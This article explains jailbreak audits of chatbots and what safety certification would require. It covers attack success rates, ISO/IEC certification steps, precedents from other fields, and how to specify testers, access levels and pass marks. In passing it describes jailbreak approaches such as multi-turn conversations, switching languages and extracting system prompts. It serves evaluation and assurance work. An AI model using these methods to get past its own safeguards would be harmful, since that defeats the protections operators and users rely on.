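# Jailbreak Audits and the Safety Certification of AI Systems

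## What jailbreaks, audits and certificates are

A jailbreak audit assesses whether an AI system's safeguards hold when people try to get around them. Outside testers attack the system, often a chatbot, and count how many times they get it to produce something it should have refused. Certification is a much older practice, familiar from food and consumer products, in which an independent body formally states that a product, process or organisation meets written requirements. When a chatbot withstands an audit, its owner may want to tell customers that it is certified.

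### The chatbot as a deployed system

A commercial chatbot consists of an AI model and several other parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that processes inputs to perform a task such as generating text, and a system as one or more models combined with other components for practical use. It gives the example of a chatbot that combines a general-purpose model with content filters and a user interface. Operators usually add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives at the start of every conversation. Many add tools, such as web search or access to a customer database. Operators also set account rules, which cover what people may do with the service and how the operator finds and removes those who break them.

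OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the protective layers fit together in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for instructions or planning that could enable violence. Automated tools, including classifiers and blocklists, scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff review the conversations these tools flag, and for a serious breach the company may disable the account and ban the person's other accounts. Only the refusal training is part of the model. Some of the other measures respond to behaviour over time rather than a single message, so testers whom the company has exempted from bans face a weaker system than an ordinary attacker would.

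Any of these parts can change while the others stay the same. Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt in its consumer apps, but the updates do not apply to the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Chats with web search turned on use other versions of the prompt that Anthropic does not publish. One model is therefore part of several different systems at once. Product names don't reliably identify the system either. When OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, its coding product Codex kept the July version, and the release document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by month. A business that rents its model may have no control over such changes, since providers can change most commercial language models behind an API, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out.

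### Jailbreaks, safeguards and the attack success rate

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop harmful output, such as refusal training, a filter on inputs or outputs, or account monitoring. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI system to produce what its safeguards should prevent. What counts as a jailbreak depends on what the operator prohibits. A prompt that gets a chatbot to give drug doses may be ordinary use if the chatbot serves pharmacists, but a jailbreak if it helps children with homework.

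The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts in a test that produced a prohibited output. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers calculate it. They send a prompt to the system in a particular configuration, which includes the system prompt and the settings that govern how the model picks its words. A judge, which can be a person or a piece of software, marks the response 1 if it meets the criterion for success and 0 if it does not. In the simplest case, the rate is the sum of the marks divided by the number of attempts, so ten successes in 500 attempts give a rate of 2%.

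The figure therefore depends on which attacks the testers chose, how the operator configured the system and how the judge marked the answers, and any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same. The judge's marks deserve particular suspicion. Chouldechova and colleagues call the judge an often highly imperfect stand-in for the real criterion, something like an expert's ruling on whether the answer broke the stated policy. A judge that misses violations makes a system look safer than it is.

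A rate of zero would be a striking result given the record so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, said in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Some jailbreaks are getting harder to find. The time needed to find one for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. That rise is good news about safeguards, but it also makes a clean test harder to interpret, because testers who find nothing may have met strong safeguards or may have stopped too early.

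### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, outside testers attack a company's customer-facing chatbot 500 times in March, and no attack succeeds. The company wants to advertise the chatbot as "certified safe". In June, it moves the chatbot to a new underlying model.

In March, 0 of 500 attacks succeeded, which gives an upper bound on the true success rate but does not show that it is zero. The story omits important details, including what the testers were trying to make the chatbot do, how long they spent, who paid them, and whether anyone had decided beforehand what would count as a pass.

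### Benchmark, red-team exercise, audit, attestation, certificate

People use these five terms loosely, and "certified safe" sounds authoritative because of the last one. The table shows who is behind each term and what they can credibly claim.

| | Who produces it | What that party asserts | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Anyone who runs a standard test | The system scored this much on this fixed set of tasks | The share of a published list of harmful requests that the chatbot refused |
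| Red-team exercise | Attackers on the company's staff or from outside | We tried these attacks and found these weaknesses, or none | The 500 attempts and the testers' notes on them |
| Audit | An auditor, internal or independent | The system meets these requirements to this extent | A report that compares the March results with a written pass mark |
| Attestation | Whoever takes responsibility for the statement | The evidence demonstrates that the system meets the requirements | A signed statement by the company that the chatbot met its pass mark |
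| Certificate | An independent body | The same, on the word of a party that neither supplies nor uses the system | A statement by a certification body that names the version and the requirements |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, which makes scores easy to compare and also lets developers know what to prepare for. Red-teaming is a search for weaknesses, and it traditionally produced a description of how a system fails. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that red teams increasingly report numbers. These look like benchmark scores, but one team's 500 attacks may have little in common with another's.

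Testing counts as an audit only when there is a requirement to test against. The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, the two bodies that write most international technical standards. It describes an audit as gathering information about something and evaluating it objectively to determine how far it meets requirements defined beforehand. If nobody in the example wrote down in advance what the chatbot had to withstand, the March exercise was red-teaming, however skilled the testers were. If somebody did, and the testers were independent, it was a point-in-time audit, meaning an independent assessment of one version of a system on stated dates, with no later checks.

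Conformity assessment is the whole activity of showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. An audit produces findings. An attestation requires someone to review those findings, decide that they demonstrate conformity, and issue a statement saying so. The ISO/IEC standard names the statement according to who issues it. It is a declaration if the issuer is the company that provides the product, and certification if the issuer is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A customer can also attest to a supplier's product, but the standard has no special term for that.

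The outside testers in the example may count as part of the company. Under the ISO/IEC definitions, an external body counts as part of a company for this purpose if it acts on the company's behalf and under its control, as a consultant does when performing internal audits. This may apply to hired testers who attack what the company tells them to attack and report only to the company. The testers delivered results, but nobody issued a certificate. "Certified safe" is the company's own phrase and at best a declaration. ISO/IEC note that even a genuine certificate is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee.

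Accreditation is formal recognition that a testing or certification body is competent and impartial, so it can apply to a laboratory but not to a chatbot. National bodies such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service and the Standards Council of Canada grant it. *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by the Certification Working Group, whose experts come from universities, companies and non-profit groups, explains that a certifier will typically need accreditation to offer legitimate services. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF), for years the international association in this field, ceased operations on 1 January 2026. The archived site that carries the IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) now directs readers to Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

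Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It means evidence and review that give others justified confidence in a claim about a system, and every item in the table can contribute to it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) draw the distinction differently in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They borrow from business accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. For them, an audit looks mainly at a system's outcomes after deployment, while assurance covers the system's whole life and includes audits as one major element. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for the wider activity. A reader therefore cannot tell from either word in a company's announcement what the assessors examined, and has to check.

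### Auditing a model, a system or an organisation

An audit of a chatbot can examine the model, the deployed system or the organisation behind it. An auditor of a model tests the model by itself, sometimes using a version from which the developer has removed most safeguards, to learn what it can do. An auditor of a deployed system tests the version customers use, including its system prompt, filters and tools. An auditor of an organisation reads policies and minutes and interviews staff to learn how the company decides what to release and what it does when something goes wrong.

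Test results for a model do not carry over to the system built around it. A model that can be jailbroken may sit behind a filter that blocks harmful answers, and a model that refuses reliably may become dangerous once an operator connects it to tools the testers never saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) calls it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about the whole after examining one part in isolation. It therefore recommends that auditors of the leading AI developers examine the entire company. Harm can come from stolen model weights or from a model that the company uses only internally, and no test of the public chatbot would reveal either.

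Brundage and colleagues' proposal is about the firms that build the most capable models. The company in the example may only be a customer of such a firm, and they hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model or system has also been audited. That seems right for claims about the whole product, but less clearly so for a narrow claim about jailbreaks, which testers can check by attacking the finished chatbot, however little they know about the underlying model.

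The most common confusion is to take a certificate for an organisation as a certificate for its product. A management-system certificate covers how an organisation runs its processes, so a company could hold a valid one while its chatbot routinely fails under attack. The certificates best known to business readers are of this type, including those for the quality-management standard ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001. The Certification Working Group found in 2024 that people often mistake such certificates for product certificates, which follow different procedures, and argued that AI needs schemes that combine the two.

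After the change of model in June, a March audit of the old model gives a customer no direct evidence about the new one, and a March audit of the system covered a combination of parts that no longer exists. A certificate for the company's management processes could still be valid, because it never concerned the chatbot's answers.

### Who relies on the answer

Certificates appeal to buyers because someone else has tested the system, and few firms that buy a chatbot can attack it competently themselves. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let enterprises and government agencies share an assessment instead of each attempting their own. They add that courts have not settled what reasonable care means in deploying advanced AI. If harm follows, a buyer who relied on a recognised independent assessment has much better evidence that it took reasonable care than one who relied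 on an advertisement.

Regulators have a related need, because governments usually set and enforce rules but leave the auditing to others. Insurers need verified, standardized data to tell careful companies from careless ones and set premiums accordingly. Because they lack this data, some have excluded AI-related harms from their policies. Users are in the weakest position because they cannot inspect the system, they bear some of the harm when it fails, and they will probably read "safe" in its everyday sense, as covering wrong medical advice as much as jailbreaks. Brundage and colleagues use the accountants' term "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do.

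Loose use of the word "certified" also hurts honest competitors, because a company that pays for a demanding assessment gains nothing from it if others can call themselves certified after a cheap test. More third-party testing does not automatically fix this. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology in September 2026, surveyed proposals ranging from independent audits of particular uses to private organisations that would certify models, and warned that a badly designed arrangement could protect AI companies more than people. It gave the example of New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change much of what employers do.

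The company in the example must therefore answer two questions before it prints anything. The first is whether the March result can count as certification, given that the testers may not have been independent, there may have been no set requirement, and the chatbot has since changed. The second is what a certifier of chatbots should assert. No number of failed attacks could establish that a chatbot is safe without qualification, so an honest certifier would have to make a narrower claim that can be tested and still matters to buyers.

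## What a certificate requires beyond an audit

Certification follows a fixed sequence of steps, and a jailbreak audit completes only the first two. The sequence comes from ISO/IEC 17000, the vocabulary standard that defines audit and attestation, and ISO/IEC 17065 turns it into rules for bodies that certify products, processes and services. The *ISO/IEC 17065 Sample Checklist* (2021), which the International Accreditation Service (IAS) uses to examine certifiers, reproduces those rules clause by clause.

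The checklist follows the 2012 edition, and a new edition is close. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took public comments on the final draft until 28 October 2026. The steps should stay the same. According to JSA's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (2026), a July briefing from the Japanese Standards Association, the revisers are only updating terms and references and replacing one clause about certifiers' internal management.

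### From the March test to a certificate

Certification needs a scheme, which is a set of rules that describes the thing under assessment, identifies the requirements and sets out the method. The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to designing schemes, allows a scheme to be used only once or even agreed orally (ISO/IEC, 2025). The requirements matter more, and under ISO/IEC 17065 they must come from a standard or a similar document. They can be as general as "safe to use", but the 17067 draft recommends stating them as results, with limits and tolerances. For a chatbot, that might be a maximum attack success rate for specified harms and a specified level of attacker.

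Selection is the planning step. The certifier agrees on the scope with the client and checks that it has the competence to do the work. If it has never handled this type of product, it must record why it considers itself able to, and if it lacks the competence, it must decline. For a chatbot, selection means fixing the version, system prompt, filters and tools, and then choosing the attacks. Certifiers have no agreed way to describe the system under assessment, and the forthcoming international guide to AI certification schemes does not define one, according to a proposal on the site of the British standards body, BSI. A standard to fill the gap was still at the proposal stage in July 2026, according to *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a listing from Serbia's standards institute, ISS.

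Determination is the gathering of evidence, which includes the 500 attacks in March. A certifier can test the product itself or hire a laboratory, which must meet ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The rules also allow tests in the client's own laboratory, provided the certifier manages the work closely enough to have confidence in the results and keeps records that justify that confidence. The certifier must tell the client about every failure to meet a requirement. A client who wants to continue can fix the problem and have the certifier check the fix. Checking a repaired plug is straightforward, but a developer who retrains a chatbot to block one jailbreak slightly changes the system that the earlier attacks failed against, so the certifier has to judge how many of those attacks to repeat.

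Review is the first step that the March exercise lacks. Someone who took no part in the evaluation has to consider whether the selection and testing were suitable and adequate, and whether the results bear on the requirements. In a jailbreak test, this reviewer might notice that all 500 attempts were in English, or that the testers stopped after two days. The separation is strict but allows some flexibility. When a certifier asked whether a person who had observed an audit could also review it, European Accreditation's *Question 37.6 Independency of reviewer* (2019) replied that an observer is not normally involved in the evaluation, but that the person's exact role has to be clear. By that reasoning, a supervisor who watched the attacks could probably review the results, but one who suggested attacks could not.

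The decision follows the review, and ISO/IEC call it "the defining activity of conformity assessment". One or more people who took no part in the evaluation decide whether the evidence demonstrates that the product meets the requirements. The reviewer may also make this decision. The certifier cannot delegate this authority, and if it refuses a certificate, it must give the client its reasons. Nobody in the March exercise had the authority to refuse a certificate. The testers could report zero successes, but the company was free to decide how to use that result.

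Attestation is the issuing of the certificate, which has to identify the certifier, the client, the scope, the date and any expiry date. The date cannot be earlier than the decision to certify. The certifier also cannot issue the certificate until the client has signed an agreement promising, among other things, to keep its advertising within the certificate's scope and to report without delay any change that might affect conformity. A red-team contract could include such terms but does not have to. Under a certification agreement, the company in the example would have had to report the June change of model before or as it happened, and the certifier would have had to decide how to respond.

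The last step, surveillance, repeats some of the earlier steps to keep the certificate valid. It applies only where the scheme or the standard requires it. A scheme can instead set an expiry date, after which the client must start again, or it can do both. One example in the draft is a scheme for boat-docking services, with yearly inspections and audits and a certificate that expires after three years.

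A jailbreak audit, even a very good one by independent testers, leaves out the review, the decision and the attestation, and usually the continuing agreement as well. According to the draft of ISO/IEC 17067, a laboratory may report that the items it tested met a requirement, but that finding applies only to those items and is not a statement of conformity.

A company that already has a test report can add the missing steps afterwards, within limits. Under the rules that IAS reproduces, a certifier may rely on results from before the application only if it takes responsibility for them and satisfies itself that the testers met the same requirements as a laboratory it had hired. For the March test, the certifier would need to know who the testers were, what configuration they attacked and how they judged the answers. If the testers kept poor records, it would have to repeat the work.

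### What a one-time test can certify

Product certification schemes differ mainly in what the certifier does after issuing the certificate. ISO/IEC 17067 sorts them into numbered types. The edition in force dates from 2013, but the types below follow the 2025 draft of the second edition (ISO/IEC, 2025). In June 2026, ISO listed that edition as a final draft awaiting approval. ISO/IEC wrote the types with factories in mind, so the chatbot equivalents are adaptations.

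| Type | Checks after the certificate | Chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers the type of product tested, as a sample represents it | One attack campaign against one version |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers a whole batch | One campaign, covering every running copy of that version |
| 2 | Tests on samples from the open market | Repeated attacks through ordinary customer accounts |
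| 3 | Tests on samples from the factory, and assessment of production | Attacks on each version before release, and checks on how the company releases it |
| 4 | Tests on samples from the market, the factory or both, and assessment of production | Attacks before release, after release or both, and checks on the release process |
| 5 | The checks of type 4, with an audit of the management system as a further option | The same attacks, with checks on the release process, on how the company manages safety, or on both |
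| 6 | For services and processes: periodic assessment of the service and audits of the management system | Regular checks of the live chatbot and of the company that runs it |

A one-time test can support a certificate under Type 1a. A certifier that runs the full sequence on one version of a chatbot and finds that it meets the requirements may issue a certificate and never examine the product again. The draft requires no surveillance for this type because the attestation covers only the items the certifier examined, not anything the manufacturer makes later.

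Under type 1a, the certifier may let a manufacturer cite the certificate as the basis for its own declaration that later items conform. That declaration is only the manufacturer's word, but it is often reasonable for kettles, because the factory is trying to make the same kettle every time. Copies of a software version, unlike kettles, are identical, so a test of one covers all of them if they have the same configuration. But the next version of a chatbot is supposed to be different. The company in the example could not honestly declare in June that its chatbot conformed to the type certified in March, because it had replaced the part that generates the answers.

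Type 1a also gives no right to display a mark of conformity, which the draft reserves for certification that includes surveillance or covers a whole batch. The holder may show the certificate but can't put a mark on the chat window. Type 1b allows a mark on the items in the batch. A certifier might treat all running copies of one version as a batch, but would then need a way to remove the mark when the operator changed the version.

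Every type above 1b gives a certifier a way to notice change, but each has a weakness that also applies to software. Under type 2, the certifier sees what customers receive, but according to the draft, the product is already on the market by the time the certifier finds a serious fault. Under type 3, the certifier can catch the fault before release but will miss anything that goes wrong on the way to the customer, which for a chatbot could include a system prompt that a business customer writes after the developer's tests. Types 5 and 6 include an audit of the company's management system, for which ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard. This audit can show whether anyone retests after an update, which helps between attack campaigns but cannot replace them.

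The second edition of ISO/IEC 17067 extends the standard from product certification to conformity assessment in general. JSA link this change to AI, arguing that because AI systems keep learning and changing, schemes need to combine product certification with other forms, such as management-system certification. A joint committee is using ISO/IEC 17067 as the foundation for ISO/IEC 42007, a guide that ISO describe as a high-level framework for AI conformity assessment schemes, including certification schemes. The guide is still a draft, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026) gives 3 November 2026 as the end of public comments. For now, a company that wants its chatbot certified has to find or write a scheme without it.

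### Should "certified" imply continuing checks?

A stricter usage would reserve "certified" for schemes with surveillance, because somebody who sees the word on a website in October takes it to describe the product in October, and a type 1a certificate from March does not support that reading. Common practice also leans this way. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a study for the UK communications regulator, reviewed 11 accreditation and certification schemes in health, AI, cybersecurity, sustainability and aviation, and found that most require periodic renewal, often every year. The schemes were chosen for variety and the research was limited to seven weeks of desk work, so the finding only suggests what is common. It also concerns renewal rather than surveillance, and a scheme can require renewal by setting an expiry date without any checks in between.

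The formal definitions do not support the stricter usage. The ISO/IEC 17000 definition does not mention surveillance, and the minimum content of a product certification scheme in the draft of ISO/IEC 17067 ends with the issue of the certificate. The Certification Working Group also set no conditions for what happens afterwards.

They add, however, that certifiers typically attest by issuing a "mark" or "label", and the existing rules for these already support the stricter view. Under ISO/IEC 17065, a certifier that authorises continuing use of a mark on a certified type of product, or for a service, must carry out periodic surveillance. A chatbot that a company runs continuously for its customers seems much more like a service than a product, and displaying a badge beside the chat window is clearly continuing use. A certifier that let the company display the badge for a year on the basis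 of one week's attacks alone would be breaking the standard. It could, however, properly issue a dated certificate without a badge.

Reserving the word "certified" for schemes with surveillance would not protect buyers much by itself, because companies would switch to "independently verified", which has no formal rules. Surveillance can also be nearly useless if it is infrequent. If a certifier checks a chatbot once a year and the chatbot changes every month, the certificate describes an outdated version for most of the year. A one-time certificate that clearly states the version and dates it covers would mislead fewer people. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 leaves the frequency of surveillance to the scheme's owner, who should consider the nature of the product and the probability and consequences of failure, and who may choose continuous automated monitoring instead of periodic visits.

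The strict view is therefore wrong that certification by definition requires surveillance, but it is mostly right about chatbots. Apart from the use of a mark, the draft says surveillance may be needed when the product can change significantly over time and when a company provides a service continuously. A chatbot on a commercial website meets both descriptions. A one-time certificate is still not misleading if buyers can tell whether the version they are using is the certified one. Business customers who pin a version by contract may be able to tell, but members of the public cannot, because they see only a product name.

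### How other fields certify things that change

Older assurance programmes have dealt with changing products for decades, and their solutions differ. For a software company, the most readily available is SOC 2, a report that buyers of cloud services commonly request. An accounting firm examines a company's controls, meaning its measures for security and related aims, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A Type 1 report gives the accountants' opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. A Type 2 report covers a period and adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout it. The AICPA does not fix the length of the period, and companies commonly choose between three and twelve months. Neither report has a formal expiry date, but buyers tend to want a new one each year. Neither is strictly a certificate,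 even if a vendor calls it one.

The distinction between a report on a date and a report on a period also applies well to jailbreak audits. A jailbreak test run in March, like a Type 1 report, describes one moment, and a vendor that had to put "Type 1" beside its claim would mislead fewer buyers. A period report would also suit the parts of a chatbot's safeguards that people operate. An auditor could sample six months of flagged conversations and check that staff reviewed them on time, or check that the vendor retested the chatbot after every change to its system prompt.

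Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to audit in this way, because an accountant works largely from records and a jailbreak that succeeds unnoticed leaves no record of a failure. A Type 2 report also covers a past period. A door lock that worked from January to June will probably work in July, but a filter that stopped every attack in those months did so against the attacks people knew at the time, and somebody may publish a better one on 1 July.

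Cryptographic certificates are the most strictly tied to versions. FIPS 140-3 is the US government standard for cryptographic modules, the components that encrypt data. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated modules. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review the results and issue the certificates. Each certificate names the module's exact version and the environments in which the laboratory tested it. It normally lasts five years, after which the module moves to a public list of historical validations and agencies should no longer choose it for new systems. If the vendor changes the module, the new version is not validated until the laboratory submits the change and the validation programme accepts it. A change that does not affect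 security needs little or no retesting, while a large one needs a full validation.

A chatbot certifier should follow the FIPS 140-3 programme for cryptographic modules in naming the exact version on the certificate and keeping a public list where buyers can check whether a validation is still active. Copying the programme's treatment of changes would work very badly. An agency that installs an urgent security fix may end up running an unvalidated module, when leaving the vulnerability open would have kept the certificate valid. The programme has a special route for fixes to known vulnerabilities, but it still takes time. OpenAI's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol came out about a month apart, and an operator may want to adjust a filter within hours of learning about a new jailbreak. Under rules like those of FIPS 140-3, the operator would lose its certificate each time it made such a safety fix.

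The five-year term makes little sense for a chatbot either. A laboratory can check much of a cryptographic module against known correct outputs, which stay correct, but nobody has a list of correct outputs for everything an attacker might type into a chatbot.

Common Criteria, the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, is closer to jailbreak testing because its laboratories try to break the product. They rate attackers by factors such as time, expertise and equipment, and a certificate can require the product to resist anything from a basic attacker to a highly capable one. Each certificate applies to a specific version of the product in a specific configuration. About thirty countries recognise one another's results, and since June 2019 certificates under that arrangement have normally lasted five years.

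Common Criteria schemes treat minor and major changes to a certified product differently. The developer submits an analysis of the change's impact. If the certifier agrees that the effect on security is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without a new evaluation. Otherwise, a laboratory evaluates the product again. A developer can also ask for a reassessment of an unchanged product, in which the laboratory repeats its search for vulnerabilities with up-to-date attacks.

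Reassessment is probably the most useful idea in any of these programmes for a chatbot certifier, because it means retesting even an unchanged product when the attacks used in the earlier test have aged. The attacker ratings are nearly as useful, because a buyer can weigh a claim like "no successes against a skilled attacker with a week". The distinction between minor and major changes does not transfer to chatbots. A firewall developer can often show from the design that a new menu has no connection to the code that blocks traffic, but a chatbot developer usually cannot show that a new paragraph in the system prompt has no effect on what the model refuses. A certifier that applied the distinction strictly would have to treat most updates as major, and Common Criteria evaluations often take many months.

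American medical-device law deals with frequent updates by approving them in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Because this would be a heavy burden for software that improves with new data, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, starting in December 2022. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the manufacturer describe the modifications it intends to make, set out how it will develop, test and introduce them, including the results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A significant change outside the plan still needs one,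 and the plan has to keep the device within its intended use.

Of the four precedents, this one fits the update problem best. A chatbot company and its certifier could agree beforehand that the company may edit the system prompt or tighten a filter, as long as it reruns a stated set of attacks and their success rate stays below a stated limit. The company could then respond to a new jailbreak the same day and keep its certificate. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 already allows for such an arrangement by suggesting that a scheme define how far a product can change before it needs a new assessment.

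The analogy with medical devices only partly holds, because attackers adapt to the test. A tumour does not change its appearance to evade a particular scanner, so a manufacturer can specify a test in 2026 that will still be useful in 2028. People trying to jailbreak a chatbot, however, look for attacks that the agreed set leaves out. A plan that covers only the manufacturer's modifications would also not require a retest when someone finds a new attack. A certifier would have to add that requirement and keep the right to replace the attacks in the set.

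A device manufacturer can describe its next version in advance because it will build it, but a company that rents a model from a provider may not learn about the next model until everyone else does. The company could include prompt edits and filter settings in a plan, but it could hardly have described its June model in March, and switching to that model would have required the certifier to return to selection.

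## Defining the claim and running the test

Before the attacks begin, the company and the testers have to turn the written requirement into a testable claim. "Our chatbot resists jailbreaks" is too vague. The company in the example could instead claim that a named version of the chatbot, in a recorded configuration, gives prohibited answers in less than a stated share of attempts by attackers with a stated level of skill, kind of access, and amount of time. Most of the procedure consists of specifying these details, and the attacks come late.

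Two published tests are useful guides because their designers made opposite choices at almost every step. The first is the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, which compares how safely a system answers with and without an attack. It comes from MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and academics that develops standard tests for AI. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) presented a draft, v0.5, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reported the first full run. The second is *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), in which researchers at McGill University in Canada attacked four consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI) in May and June 2026.

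### Recording the version and configuration

The testers first record what they are about to attack. The record should include the version, system prompt, filters and tools fixed at selection, as well as the model's settings, the type of account and the dates. Goel and colleagues would also give auditors a log of every prompt and response, with timestamps and digital fingerprints that reveal later tampering.

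The main choice at this step is whether to test the model or the full product. Steel and colleagues did both for three of the four chatbots. They reached the models through an API, where developers add few filters, and the products through a browser, as a logged-in customer would. An API test is easier to repeat, and its result matters to every company that builds on the model. A product test includes the filters and instructions that protect real customers, but outside testers may not know which model is answering. ChatGPT's website gave the researchers' free account the small GPT-5.3-mini 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 otherwise, sometimes switching in the middle of a conversation. Through the API, they had attacked a third model, GPT-5.3-chat. More of their attacks failed on the website, but they could not tell whether this was because of the filters or the difference in models.

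A company that commissions its own test can avoid this problem by giving the testers its server logs. It can also supply a fresh account for every conversation, which the McGill researchers could not arrange. All four products had memory features, so a refusal in one conversation might have influenced the next conversation on the same account.

For a claim about a customer-facing chatbot, the testers should attack the full product. An API test of the same model is also worth adding because it shows how much the chatbot depends on filters that somebody could later switch off. Open-weight models need different treatment because anyone can download them. For the safety index launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ran such models on its own machines without safety filters, as a motivated attacker could.

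### Listing the prohibited outputs

The list of prohibited outputs must be concrete enough for two judges to mark the same answer the same way. Steel and colleagues started from the seven kinds of harmful content in Bill C-34, a proposed Canadian online-safety law. They excluded child sexual abuse material for legal reasons and turned the other six into ten specific targets, such as bullying messages aimed at a particular child. Maple and colleagues used eleven hazard categories, from violent crime to defamation, with 24 prompts in each. They dropped a twelfth, specialised advice, because the MLCommons standard allows full answers to medical or legal questions if the system adds a disclaimer, and a person who jailbreaks a chatbot is already ignoring its disclaimers.

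A short list of extreme harms makes responses easier to judge and failures hard to dispute. Artificial Analysis used such a list and left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement. Maple and colleagues object that tests confined to weapons and cyberattacks miss the hate, self-harm and ordinary crime that a general-purpose chatbot will encounter. Neither a short list nor a broader one is enough for a company's own chatbot. A retailer, for example, may also need its chatbot to refuse to promise unauthorised refunds, which no public benchmark is likely to test.

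Testers must also define how bad an answer has to be to count as a violation. AILuminate v1.0 gives every answer two scores from 0 to 2. One measures whether the answer treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gives information that materially helps someone carry it out. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either scale is a violation. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies. An answer that condemns a crime and then explains how to commit it therefore fails, while one that repeats common knowledge in a neutral tone passes.

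Researchers define a successful attack in very different ways. Some count an attack as successful if the model does not openly refuse, some if it makes a real attempt to answer, and others only if it delivers what the attacker wanted. Maple and colleagues could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks and cite these differing definitions as one reason.

### Describing the attacker

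No chatbot resists every attacker, so anyone who claims a chatbot is safe has to say which attackers the testers imitated. The description should cover their skill, time, languages and access to the system, and the number of turns in a conversation.

Passing a single-turn test supports only a claim about single-turn attacks. Each AILuminate attack is a single message, which makes the test cheap and easy to repeat. The McGill attacks were conversations of up to 20 turns, in which the attacker could build on earlier answers. Cisco (2026) criticises AILuminate and other single-turn benchmarks for systematically understating the risk from attackers who keep trying. Cisco sells AI security products and so has a commercial interest in this criticism, but academic work supports it. Steel and colleagues cite research in which multi-turn attacks succeeded 96% of the time against a model that people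 had considered nearly immune to single-message attacks.

Testers should include the languages that customers use and at least a few others, since an attacker can choose any language the model understands. The McGill team ran attacks in English and French and mostly found small differences between the two. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash through the API, where attacks succeeded in 77% of English runs and 47% of French ones, so a test in French alone would have understated its vulnerability.

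Steel and colleagues tried to imitate a determined user who knows something about getting past a chatbot's refusals. Their results provide little evidence about people who ask naively or professionals with months to work.

Access is the part of the description that depends most on the company's cooperation. The table sets out four levels.

| Access | What the testers can use | In its favour | Against it |
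|---|---|---|---|
| Customer account | The public product, with its bans and limits | Matches most real attackers and covers every safeguard | Slow; the model may change unannounced |
| API | Direct calls to the model | Fast and repeatable | Misses the safeguards in the product |
| Inside information | The system prompt, filter decisions and logs | Testers can see which safeguard failed and concentrate on weak ones | Requires trust; ordinary attackers know less |
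| Model internals | The model's weights and calculations, or a copy to retrain | Covers attackers who download or steal the model | Providers of closed models seldom grant it |

Goel and colleagues describe classes of attack that require access to a model's internal calculations, its next-word probabilities, or the ability to retrain it. Neither version of the MLCommons benchmark includes these attacks. Leaving them out is reasonable for a chatbot whose model stays on its provider's servers, but it would be a serious gap for one built on an open-weight model, because every attacker has access to the model's internals.

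Inside information also helps when testing a closed chatbot. Customers do not have the system prompt, but they may extract it later, and testers who start with it waste less of their limited time. A company that gives testers only customer accounts can still make an honest claim if it states that testers had only that access.

### Setting the pass mark

The company and the testers have to agree on the pass mark before the first attack, or the company can choose a limit that the result already meets. They can choose from three main kinds of pass mark.

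The simplest claim is an absolute rate. The top AILuminate grade, "Excellent", requires that no more than 0.1% of answers are violations. A buyer can understand such a limit without knowing how any other system performed. But a system with a 1% rate against weak attacks may be less safe than one with a 5% rate against strong attacks. A low rate can also understate the risk from persistent attackers. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, puts the chance that a single attempt gets chemical-weapons help from GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

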